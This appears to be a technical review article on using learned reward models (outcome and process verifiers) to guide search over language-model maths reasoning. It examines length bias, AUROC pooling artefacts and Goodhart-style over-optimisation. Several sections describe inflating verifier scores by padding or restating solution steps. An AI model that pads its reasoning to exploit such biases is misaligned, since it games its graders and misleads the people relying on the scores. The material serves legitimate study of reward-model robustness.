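# Searching with a learned score of reasoning: length bias and over-optimisation

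## How a learned score guides a search over reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it works on a mathematics problem, it usually writes intermediate steps before its answer, and this text is its reasoning trace. The model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same problem can produce different traces and different answers. A second trained model, the classifier, can give each trace a score that estimates how likely the trace is to be correct. A search procedure uses these scores to decide which traces to keep. Much of the literature calls the classifier a verifier or a reward model, and the model that writes the traces the generator.

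The method improves accuracy by using more computation when answering, without changing the generator. It is most useful when no one has the right answer to check against, which is also when the classifier's mistakes are hardest to notice.

### One problem through the pipeline

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early version of this pipeline around GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one problem, a kennel has three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and two Bulldogs, which each eat 3. The task is to find how much food the dogs need in a week. The Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the Bulldogs 6, so the dogs need 21 kilograms a day, or 147 a week.

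One of the models multiplied 5 by 7 for the Shepherds and 2 by 7 for the Bulldogs, and answered 49. A larger model multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7, as if the kennel held one dog of each breed, and answered 56. The larger model's arithmetic is all correct, but it left out a multiplication, so a classifier that only checked the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

Suppose a generator writes five traces for the kennel problem and a classifier scores them as follows (the scores are invented).

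| Trace | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 147 | 0.81 |
| B | 147 | 0.74 |
| C | 49 | 0.88 |
| D | 56 | 0.35 |
| E | 56 | 0.30 |

The generator found the right answer twice, but a search that returns the highest-scoring trace returns C, and the kennel runs out of food on the third day.

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct, so no rule that picks among the samples can have higher accuracy. For a single problem, if each independent sample is correct with probability $p$, then $n$ samples include a correct one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.1$, this probability is 88% for twenty samples. Across a benchmark, $p$ varies between problems, and using its average in the formula can give the wrong coverage. For example, if a generator always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its average $p$ is 0.5, but its coverage stays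 at 50% however many samples it draws.

### What each classifier takes in and puts out

An outcome reward model takes a problem and a finished solution and outputs one number $r$, usually read as the probability that the solution is correct. Each training solution has a label $y$, which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss $-[y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)]$, which is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

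A process reward model (PRM) scores the latest step of a solution, given the problem and the steps written so far. Ideally, the score reflects only whether that step is correct. A search that compares whole solutions also needs an aggregation rule, such as taking the product or the minimum, to combine each solution's step scores into a single score.

A value model takes in the same partial solution but estimates the chance that continuing it will lead to a correct answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish between evaluating the current step and predicting the future. The two scores can differ. "The kennel has five dogs" is a true first step, and a PRM should give it a high score. But if the generator tends to go on to mistakenly multiply five dogs by 5 kilograms, the step has a low value. Conversely,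 a wrong step that the generator usually corrects can have a decent value. Value also depends on the generator, since a stronger one recovers from more bad starts.

The names are less tidy in practice. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained their outcome reward model to make a prediction after every step, with the verdict on the final answer as the label each time. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, showed why this produces a value model. Take all the sampled solutions that begin with the same partial solution $x$, say $k$ of them, with final-answer labels $y_1,\dots,y_k$. The score $f(x)$ that minimises the squared error $\sum_i (f(x)-y_i)^2$ is the mean label,

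$$f(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}y_i,$$

which is the fraction of those solutions that ended correctly, and so an estimate of the chance of success from $x$. A long partial solution may occur only once in the training data, in which case the model has to generalise from similar ones. Confusion runs the other way too. The classifier in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) carries the name PRM, although, as the paper itself notes, its step scores are estimates of value. The labels are a better guide to what a score means than the name is.

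### Where the labels come from

The easiest label to obtain comes from checking the final answer against a reference. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions for each training problem and labelled them this way. The method needs problems with known, checkable answers, and it accepts any solution that reaches the right answer, even through bad reasoning. A trace for the kennel problem that added 15 and 6 to get 20 but still gave 147 as its final answer would count as correct.

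People can label the steps instead. Uesato's team gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but subtly misleading or a poor suggestion. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions. When choosing solutions to label, they favoured ones that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under their current PRM, because each had to contain at least one mistake that the PRM had missed.

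Human marking is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with sampled continuations. To label a step, a language model finishes the solution from that step several times, and each final answer is checked. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. If eight continuations follow a step in the kennel problem and three reach the correct answer, 147, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

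These labels measure value, so using them as labels of correctness introduces noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that a continuation can reach the right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right one. Hard labels are especially prone to the first problem, since one lucky recovery in eight continuations is enough to mark a wrong step as correct. Value also depends on how many steps remain. If each remaining step of a correct partial solution succeeds 95% of the time, with no recovery from an error, the solution's true value is about 0.60 with ten steps left and 0.95 with one step left. A soft label can therefore rise along a trace even when the later steps are no better reasoned than the earlier ones.

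*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes other pipelines that mix these methods. Some label steps with formal proof tools, and others ask a human annotator only when the automatic signal is uncertain.

### When each search uses the score

Best-of-$n$ is the simplest search. The generator writes $n$ complete solutions, the classifier scores them, and the search returns the one with the highest score. Because scoring happens only after the solutions are complete, it doesn't affect what the generator writes.

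Score-weighted voting also waits for complete solutions, but it adds up the scores of all those that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r_i.$$

In the kennel example, the scores total 1.55 for 147, 0.88 for 49 and 0.65 for 56, so the vote returns 147, whereas best-of-n returned 49. If all the scores were equal, this would be ordinary majority voting. Voting works only where a program can tell that two answers are the same, which is easy for integers and hard for proofs.

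Step-level beam search scores solutions before they are finished. In the version described in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, the generator writes $N$ candidate first steps, the classifier scores them, the search keeps the best $N/M$, and the generator writes $M$ continuations of each. With $N=16$ and $M=4$, the search keeps four partial solutions each round and expands them into sixteen for the next. This repeats until the solutions are complete or the search reaches 40 rounds, and a weighted vote then determines the answer. The search never returns to a partial solution it has discarded. A variant called lookahead search generates a few more steps from each candidate and scores the candidate by the result.

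*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that beam search and best-of-n are the two extremes of one algorithm, which scores candidates once every $g$ steps. It is beam search when $g=1$ and best-of-n when $g$ equals the length of a full solution. For a ten-step solution, beam search makes ten rounds of selection, most of them among unfinished solutions, while best-of-n makes one.

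Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree of partial solutions and can return to a branch it had neglected. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes a cycle of four phases. The search walks down the tree, balancing branches with high average scores against branches it has rarely tried. It adds new steps at the end of that path. The generator then completes a solution from there. Finally, the search uses the finished solution's score to update the averages along the path, and these averages guide its later walks. Other versions score the partial solution directly and skip the completion.

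### The proxy score and the true objective

All of these procedures maximise a proxy score, which is the classifier's number or some total of such numbers. The true objective is what the user wants, here usually a correct answer. Under Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s about monetary policy, a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Among unselected traces, a high score may go along with correctness quite reliably. But selecting for high scores favours everything that raises the score, including features unrelated to correctness. If the selection goes far enough, a higher proxy score can come with lower accuracy, which is called over-optimisation.

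A classifier can do well on the usual measures and still give its highest score to an incorrect trace. One common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose there are 100 traces for one problem, 10 of them correct, and the classifier ranks one incorrect trace first, the 10 correct traces next, and the other 89 incorrect ones last. It orders 890 of the 900 pairs of a correct and an incorrect trace properly, so its AUROC is 0.989, yet best-of-n over these traces returns a wrong answer. This happens because AUROC gives every pair the same weight, while best-of-n uses only the top-scoring trace. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) therefore reports the accuracy of the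 selected answers as a separate measure.

An AUROC computed over many problems at once can also overstate how useful a classifier is for search. Part of the AUROC may come from telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help a search that only compares traces for the same problem.

Rare correct answers make matters worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a classifier that simply accepts or rejects, with the search picking at random among the accepted traces. Let the classifier accept a correct trace with probability $\tau$ and an incorrect one with probability $f$. The chance that an accepted trace is correct is then

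$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a hard problem where only 1% of traces are correct ($p=0.01$), and a fairly good classifier that accepts 90% of correct traces ($\tau=0.9$) and 5% of incorrect ones ($f=0.05$). The classifier is right about 95% of all traces, but only about 15% of the traces it accepts are correct. Drawing more samples doesn't raise that share, because correct and incorrect acceptances grow in the same proportion.

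### Length confound and length bias

Length is an obvious example of a feature that could raise the score without improving the answer. In the kennel problem, the two wrong traces from Cobbe's models are each a line shorter than the correct solution because they skip part of the calculation. On a mixed set of problems, wrong traces could easily be longer on average, since hard problems tend to need longer traces and also produce more errors. In both cases length helps predict correctness, so a classifier can reduce its training loss by using it.

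A correlation of this kind in the data is a length confound. A classifier has a length bias if its score changes with length when content and correctness stay fixed. A confound in the training data can cause a bias, but finding either one does not show that the other exists.

One can test for a length confound without a classifier by comparing the lengths of traces labelled correct and incorrect, preferably within the same problem to control for difficulty. To test for length bias, one lengthens a trace without changing its argument, for instance by restating the question, and scores both versions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several benchmarks built on similar controlled edits, including reWordBench, which rewrites a classifier's input in ways that preserve its meaning or the proper ranking.

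A correlation between score and length is not enough to show that a classifier has a length bias. If long traces are usually wrong, an accurate classifier will give them low scores without being biased. The absence of a correlation doesn't rule out bias either, because a bias in favour of long traces could offset the lower scores they get for being wrong more often.

Editing solutions to test for length bias is also difficult, because padding rarely changes only the length. A repeated sentence might reasonably count as a flaw, and Lightman's annotators could have marked it neutral. Splitting one step into two adds almost no words but gives a PRM one more score to combine. Researchers therefore have to state whether they are varying words or steps, and what they hold constant.

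The kind of search determines how much harm a bias in the score can do. If the score favours long traces, best-of-n can only pick the longer ones from those already sampled, whereas a step-level search can make a trace longer by repeatedly choosing steps that extend it.

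## How length and correctness are related in reasoning traces

Whether a classifier learns a length bias depends partly on how well length predicts correctness in its training data. Length can be a strong predictor, because wrong traces are usually longer than correct ones. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten traces per question from two small reasoning models, on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. On MATH, traces from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview averaged about 2,500 tokens when correct and 6,100 when wrong. The other model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, showed a similar gap on MATH but a small one on GSM8K (667 tokens when correct and 842 when wrong).

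Part of the gap on MATH probably comes from the experiment's limit of about 8,000 tokens. A model that reaches the limit before answering produces a long trace that is counted as wrong, and an average of 6,100 tokens suggests that this happened often.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed 32,768 tokens and still found a strong link between length and correctness. The study took eight traces per problem from eight models, counting the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of Qwen3 as separate models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, length alone reached an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929, meaning that a random correct trace was shorter than a random wrong one 84% to 93% of the time. Gemma-3-27B, which has no special training for long reasoning, had the highest AUROC. About 10% of its traces were wrong, but fewer than 0.1% ran out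 of tokens, so truncation explains almost none of its result.

The link between length and correctness was weaker on multiple-choice questions. The AUROC for length was 0.757 to 0.965 on three sets of open-ended mathematics problems, but 0.521 to 0.798 on two multiple-choice benchmarks. For all eight models, it was also 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500. A classifier that relied on length in competition mathematics would lose much of the benefit on other kinds of question.

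A classifier can use length without counting tokens, because many other features increase as a trace grows. Longer traces contain more hedging words, for example, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". Althoubi counted these words and treated fewer of them as a sign of a correct answer. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this count had an AUROC of 0.807, but after a statistical correction for length the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. The higher figure is therefore not good evidence that hesitation in the text reveals a faulty argument.

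### Difficulty as a common cause

Hard problems tend to produce both longer traces and more errors, so long traces can be wrong more often even if length itself does not affect correctness.

Su and colleagues' data can be used to check whether difficulty itself lengthens traces. They took the MATH questions that DeepScaleR answered correctly all ten times and split them by whether the other model also always succeeded. DeepScaleR averaged about 1,700 tokens on the questions that both models always solved, and 2,800 on those that the other model didn't always solve. Since DeepScaleR made no mistakes on either set, its own errors can't explain the extra 1,100 tokens. Among questions that the models never solved, however, harder ones didn't reliably get longer traces.

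In an invented example of how problem difficulty can affect the statistics, a generator produces ten traces for an easy problem and ten for a hard one.

| Problem | Length in tokens | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 4 | 1 |
| Easy | 300 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard | 900 | 1 | 4 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 1 | 4 |

Within each problem, short and long traces are correct equally often, 80% of the time on the easy problem and 20% on the hard one. A score that ranks shorter traces higher therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 on each problem, counting ties as half.

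The twenty pooled traces include 10 correct and 10 wrong ones, which form 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong trace. In 64 pairs, the correct trace is from the easy problem and the wrong one is from the hard problem, so the correct trace is shorter. In 4 pairs, the correct trace is from the hard problem and the wrong one is from the easy problem, so the correct trace is longer. The other 32 pairs compare traces of the same problem, where length does not predict correctness, so they count as 16. The pooled AUROC is therefore (64 + 16)/100, or 0.80. Yet a search that returned the shortest trace for each problem would be right 80% of the time on the easy problem and 20% on the hard one, the same as picking at random.

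Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both traces answer the same problem. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.32 and the between-problem AUROC is 64/68, or about 0.94. Only the within-problem term matters for search, but $\lambda$ shrinks as a benchmark gains problems. With a single trace per problem, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no information about how well a score separates correct from wrong traces for the same problem.

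In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for certainty scores on five models and three benchmarks. These scores use the generator's own next-token probabilities instead of a trained classifier. One score, based on the gap between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, had an average pooled AUROC of 0.799. It ranked pairs from different questions correctly 80.1% of the time, but pairs from the same question only 58.3% of the time. Same-question pairs made up about 1% of all pairs, so they hardly affected the pooled figure. These results are for certainty rather than length, but the formula applies to any score.

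Problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses nothing from the trace itself, and for most problems it uses only one other attempt, but its AUROC was 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be right. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 pooled over 128 MATH problems, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare. The activations contained information about the problem but almost none about whether a particular attempt would succeed.

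Althoubi's figures for length are in the same range as Bulut's for difficulty, and both sets of figures pool many problems. Althoubi's are good evidence that a classifier can reduce its training loss by using length, but much weaker evidence that length would improve a search's choices.

### Length among traces of the same problem

Su and colleagues removed the effect of question difficulty by ranking each question's ten traces from shortest to longest and computing the accuracy at each rank. Every question contributes one trace to each rank, so all ranks have the same mix of easy and hard questions.

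Accuracy peaked among the shorter traces. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the second-shortest trace for each question was the most accurate on MATH, and the fourth-shortest was the most accurate on GSM8K. For DeepScaleR, it was the shortest on MATH and the second-shortest on GSM8K. In three of the four cases, accuracy rose with length before it fell. Some of the fall may be an artefact of the 8,000-token limit, which truncates the longest traces for a question first.

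The same study reports that DeepScaleR's shortest trace was correct on over 80% of questions. This is weaker evidence for brevity than it seems, because on MATH all ten of the model's traces were correct for 71% of the questions, so the choice of trace made no difference on those.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measures each trace's length relative to the correct traces for the same question. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on easy questions and low on the hardest ones. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct trace and fell on either side. Some of this peak comes from the method, because when a question has only one or two correct traces, they are always close to their own average. Still, a selection rule can change the result only on these partly solved questions, so an average over a whole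 benchmark understates the effect of length on selection.

Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the correlation between length and correctness. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) controls for differences between questions and still finds that shorter traces are more often correct for most of the models it tests on mathematics and graduate-level science. The correlation also appears among questions with the same human difficulty rating, though some of those questions can still be much harder than others for a particular model.

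One reason a link remains is that, in some attempts at the same problem, a model may choose a bad approach, notice, and start again, which makes the trace longer and perhaps also less likely to succeed. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to hold the approach fixed. They sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and looked for pairs of traces that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. They masked the numbers in both traces, then had a language model judge whether the plans matched.

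In the unpaired data, longer traces tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.252 for Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. Among pairs of traces with the same plan, the effect nearly disappeared. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace in a pair was correct half a percentage point less often on MATH-500, with a confidence interval that just reached zero. The sizes of these two results aren't comparable, because one is a correlation and the other is a difference in accuracy. Both traces in a pair also share the same problem as well as the same plan, so the comparison can't show how much of the original correlation came from each.

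In a few cases, the longer trace was right more often, by 1.9 points for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on MATH-500 and by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B, which is not a reasoning model, on GSM8K. Wang and Reid had a language model label the extra text without knowing which trace had won. For the DeepSeek models, the extra text was more likely to include checking a step or testing an answer when the longer trace won. Restating and elaborating made no difference in any group of models. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, re-examined 6,065 pairs and confirmed the result for both groups of reasoning models.

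Length may still be useful in a search, because the candidates in best-of-n often follow different plans. A trace that abandons two plans before settling on a third will be long. If such traces fail more often, length helps predict which candidates will fail, and the same-plan comparison deliberately removes this signal.

A short trace can also be a warning sign, as in the kennel problem, where the wrong traces were the shorter ones. Bulut found a larger gap in two of the 22 MATH problems, where failed traces were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model had answered with almost no reasoning. A classifier that learned from a mixed set of problems to score short traces higher would score these failed traces above the successful ones.

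### Separating a score from length

The easiest way to check a new classifier with an impressive AUROC is to compare it with a length-only baseline, which predicts correctness from the length of each trace alone. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* to test a classifier that turns each trace into a tree of steps, branches and returns to earlier steps. For each model and benchmark they collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong traces, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the accuracies for traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

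| Benchmark | Length only | Tree classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (hardest level) | 74.1% | 80.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 67.1% | 70.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.0% | 72.4% |

The tree classifier is most accurate on programming, but the middle column shows that it adds the least there. It adds the most on MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy is much lower.

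Both columns pool different problems, so differences in difficulty can inflate both. For search, the relevant baseline returns the shortest trace for each problem. Jiang and colleagues tried it on difficult LiveCodeBench problems with ten candidates each. With candidates from the same DeepSeek model, the shortest trace was right 56.9% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the trace chosen by an outcome reward model, 55.4% for a PRM and 61.5% for the tree classifier. With candidates from another model, QwQ-32B, the shortest trace again beat the outcome reward model but lost to the PRM. The PRM was built for mathematics, so programming was an unfair test of it. The test set also seems to have been small, since 65 problems would give exactly the DeepSeek percentages. If there were 65, the shortest trace beat the outcome reward model by four problems.

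A length-only baseline can be too weak. Jiang's team used logistic regression on length, which can learn that longer traces are better or that they are worse, but not that medium-length traces are best. Since correctness rises and then falls with length within questions, a baseline that can fit a curve might do better. A classifier that only matches the baseline doesn't necessarily rely on length, because it may get different traces right. Testing whether its score and length together predict correctness better than either alone would help show whether it does.

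Another method is to regress length out. One fits the score $s$ to the length or its logarithm, $\ell$, as $s=a+b\ell+e$, and keeps the residual $e$, the part of the score that length doesn't predict. If $y$ is correctness and $\rho$ stands for a correlation, the residual's correlation with correctness is

$$\rho_{ey}=\frac{\rho_{sy}-\rho_{s\ell}\,\rho_{\ell y}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{s\ell}^2}}.$$

Suppose a score correlates 0.5 with correctness and −0.8 with length, and length correlates −0.6 with correctness. After regressing the score on length, the residual's correlation with correctness is (0.5 − 0.48)/0.6, or about 0.03, so the score seems to measure only length. But two different classifiers could have these correlations. One measures little besides length, while the other detects failed approaches, which also make traces long. The residual correlation is about 0.03 for both, so correcting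 for length removes the second classifier's real ability to find errors.

The correction can also create a signal. In Althoubi's data for Gemma-3-12B, the hedging count had an AUROC of 0.467 before the correction and 0.148 after it. A useless score should have an AUROC near 0.5, so 0.148 is a strong ranking in the wrong direction. This can happen because the formula gives a negative result when $\rho_{sy}$ is near zero and the product $\rho_{s\ell}\,\rho_{\ell y}$ is large and positive. Hedging may really accompany correct answers among Gemma's traces of similar length, or the fit may have been poor, and the AUROC doesn't show which.

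The shape of the fitted curve also matters. Althoubi used ranks instead of raw values to allow for a relationship that isn't a straight line. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) studies how changes in a model's internal state over a trace relate to the difficulty of the problem, and compares several corrections for length. In the reasoning models, a link with difficulty remained on programming problems after these corrections, but for one of the two measures its estimated strength depended on the correction.

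Fitting the correction across problems confounds length with difficulty again. Suppose a classifier gives 0.8 to every easy trace in the invented example and 0.2 to every hard one, so that it ignores length within each problem. A straight line fitted to all twenty traces falls by 0.084 for every 100 tokens. After the correction, the longer trace for each problem scores 0.084 more than the shorter one, so the search favours longer traces even though the classifier scored both the same. Subtracting each problem's average score and average length before fitting avoids this.

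Comparing length-matched pairs controls for length without fitting a curve. Each pair has a correct and a wrong trace for the same problem, with lengths within, say, 10% of each other, and the measure is how often the classifier scores the correct one higher. Neither difficulty nor length can help the classifier much, so a result well above 50% is good evidence that it responds to something else.

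Matching correct and wrong traces by length leaves many traces unpaired. If a problem's correct traces run from 300 to 500 tokens and its wrong ones from 900 to 1,500, it contributes no pairs, even though preferring shorter traces would work perfectly on it. The remaining pairs may contain unusual traces, such as wrong ones that stopped early or correct ones that digressed. Traces matched on tokens can also differ in their number of steps, which matters for a PRM. A classifier can rank every matched pair correctly and still have a length bias, because the bias only shows when the lengths differ.

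## Whether classifiers reward length and style in themselves

Since 2025, several teams have tested PRMs for length bias by padding or rewording solutions and scoring them again, and their results disagree.

### Lengthening a solution and scoring it again

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest report of a length bias. The researchers took language models' solutions to problems from MATH-500 and GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and lengthened each step. They either wrote the step twice or told the language model DeepSeek to expand it slightly while keeping its meaning, the number of steps and any mistakes. People checked 300 pairs of original and lengthened versions and judged that 95.3% had kept their meaning. The longer steps consistently got higher scores. The paper plots scores against lengths but does not give an average change, so the size of the effect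 is hard to judge.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar edit had almost no effect. GPT-4o rewrote solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first error in each solution, and then checked that the mathematics was unchanged. In one example, a short instruction to divide both sides by 4 became two full sentences saying the same thing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wordier versions scored 0.01 lower on average with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues built, and 0.03 lower with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B.

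The same team also shortened solutions, which lowered the scores by 0.01 and 0.04. If length itself affected these two PRMs' scores, the two edits should have moved them in opposite directions. The small drops look more like an effect of rewriting of any kind.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, added whole steps instead of expanding existing ones. They inserted restatements that begin with phrases such as "Let me restate what we have so far" into 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a planted error. They scored each solution by the average of its step scores. That average rose by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 38.8% with a DeepSeek PRM, 22.4% with Math-Shepherd, 11.8% with Skywork's PRM and 1.9% with one from the RLHFlow project.

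| Edit | What the score covers | PRMs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write each step twice, or have DeepSeek expand it | One step | Not named for this test | Longer steps score higher |
| Have GPT-4o make the solution wordier | Whole solution, by its lowest or last step score | Qwen, Skywork | Average change of −0.01 and −0.03 |
| Insert steps that restate earlier ones | Whole solution, by its average step score | Qwen, Skywork and three others | Gains above 10% on 1.9% to 47.6% of solutions |

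### Why the results disagree

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM hardly reacts in the second test and often gives higher scores in the third. Averaging can produce this difference by itself. If a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, and the edit adds $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the solution's score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r\right).$$

Suppose a wrong solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.55. Adding two early restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.67, a gain of 21%. The lowest score, which Tiwari's team used for this PRM, is still 0.2. Harmless restatements can raise the average whenever the solution's other steps score worse on average, even if the PRM doesn't score any step higher for being long.

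Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027 after the insertions, which by the same formula means that its restatements tended to score below the steps around them. The insertions also moved some scores up and others down regardless of correctness, which reduced the correlation between score and correctness from 0.381 to about 0.25. When Shihab and colleagues inserted neutral filler as a control, the correlation fell by only 0.012, so for this PRM the content of the extra text mattered much more than its presence.

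Averaging can't explain the disagreement between the first two tests, since neither uses it. The classifiers may differ. Zheng and colleagues don't name the PRM behind their plot, and their other experiments use several, including one they trained on PRM800K. The edits also differ. Normal solutions don't repeat a step, so a PRM's score for text that does may mean little. But the plot also covers DeepSeek's rewrites, which closely resemble GPT-4o's.

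Using the lowest and last step scores could hide part of an effect. If length raised every step's score, both would rise, and Tiwari's team would have seen it. If length raised only the scores of steps that were already doing well, the lowest score would not change. The team's checking procedure may also have removed some of the largest score changes. They inspected by hand only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5, and dropped those with flawed edits. Only GPT-4o checked the edits that moved the score less.

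Small changes are also easy to misread, because a PRM's output is a probability, and a probability near 0 or 1 moves little even when the underlying score shifts. Suppose that padding adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which the classifier converts into a probability. A step at 0.50 rises to 0.62, but a step at 0.99 rises only to 0.994. On a test set full of extreme scores, the average change would be tiny, yet a search that compared a solution with its padded version would choose the padded one every time, since it uses only the order of the scores. This effect could make a real bias look small, but it can't turn a positive bias into the slightly negative averages that Tiwari and colleagues found.

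Zheng and colleagues did run a search of this kind. For each problem, they combined eight original solutions with lengthened versions of the same eight and used a PRM to pick the best of the sixteen, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. On MATH-500, with solutions from Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM picked solutions that were on average 80% longer than those chosen after its scores were corrected for length. This difference is not strong evidence of bias in the PRM, which showed none in the other study, because the correction includes a direct penalty on length and would favour the shorter versions even if the original scores had been neutral. A PRM that chose at random between the two versions of each solution would also return many long ones.

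It is not well established that current PRMs generally give longer steps higher scores. There is stronger evidence that adding harmless steps can raise an averaged score, an effect that depends as much on the aggregation rule as on the classifier.

Insensitivity to wording also doesn't show that a PRM judges reasoning well. In the same benchmark, Tiwari's team introduced errors into the reasoning of solutions, such as unjustified assumptions. This lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered Qwen's score by 0.07 and Skywork's by 0.20. The results for pairing a solution with an unrelated question are harder to use. According to the paper's discussion, Skywork penalised the mismatch heavily and Qwen mostly missed it, but the summary table shows a larger average drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

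### Some models penalise length

The direction of the bias varies as well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models that score whole answers and learn from people's preferences between answers rather than from labels of correctness. For each GSM8K problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging about 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then made the correct answers much wordier, raising their average to 477 words. The percentages below are how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

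| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, performed at about chance when the two answers had similar lengths, so its 83.7% accuracy almost entirely reflects a preference for longer answers. It would probably have chosen a long incorrect answer about as often. The four newer models, by contrast, lost between 7.5 and 25 percentage points when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Part of the drop may be justified, since an 8-billion-parameter model asked to triple the length of a solution can add mistakes.

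Natural samples differ in length much less than these pairs do. When the team drew 64 answers to each GSM8K question, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question averaged 0.076 in absolute value across the five models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it averaged 0.10. These biases would affect a search over such samples less than they affected the scores of the rewritten answers.

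Over mixed prompts, the correlation between reward and length can have the opposite sign to a model's length bias. On RewardBench 2, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards had a correlation of 0.267 with length, but the same model penalised verbosity on GSM8K. Longer answers may be better on many of RewardBench 2's prompts, or the bias may depend on the subject.

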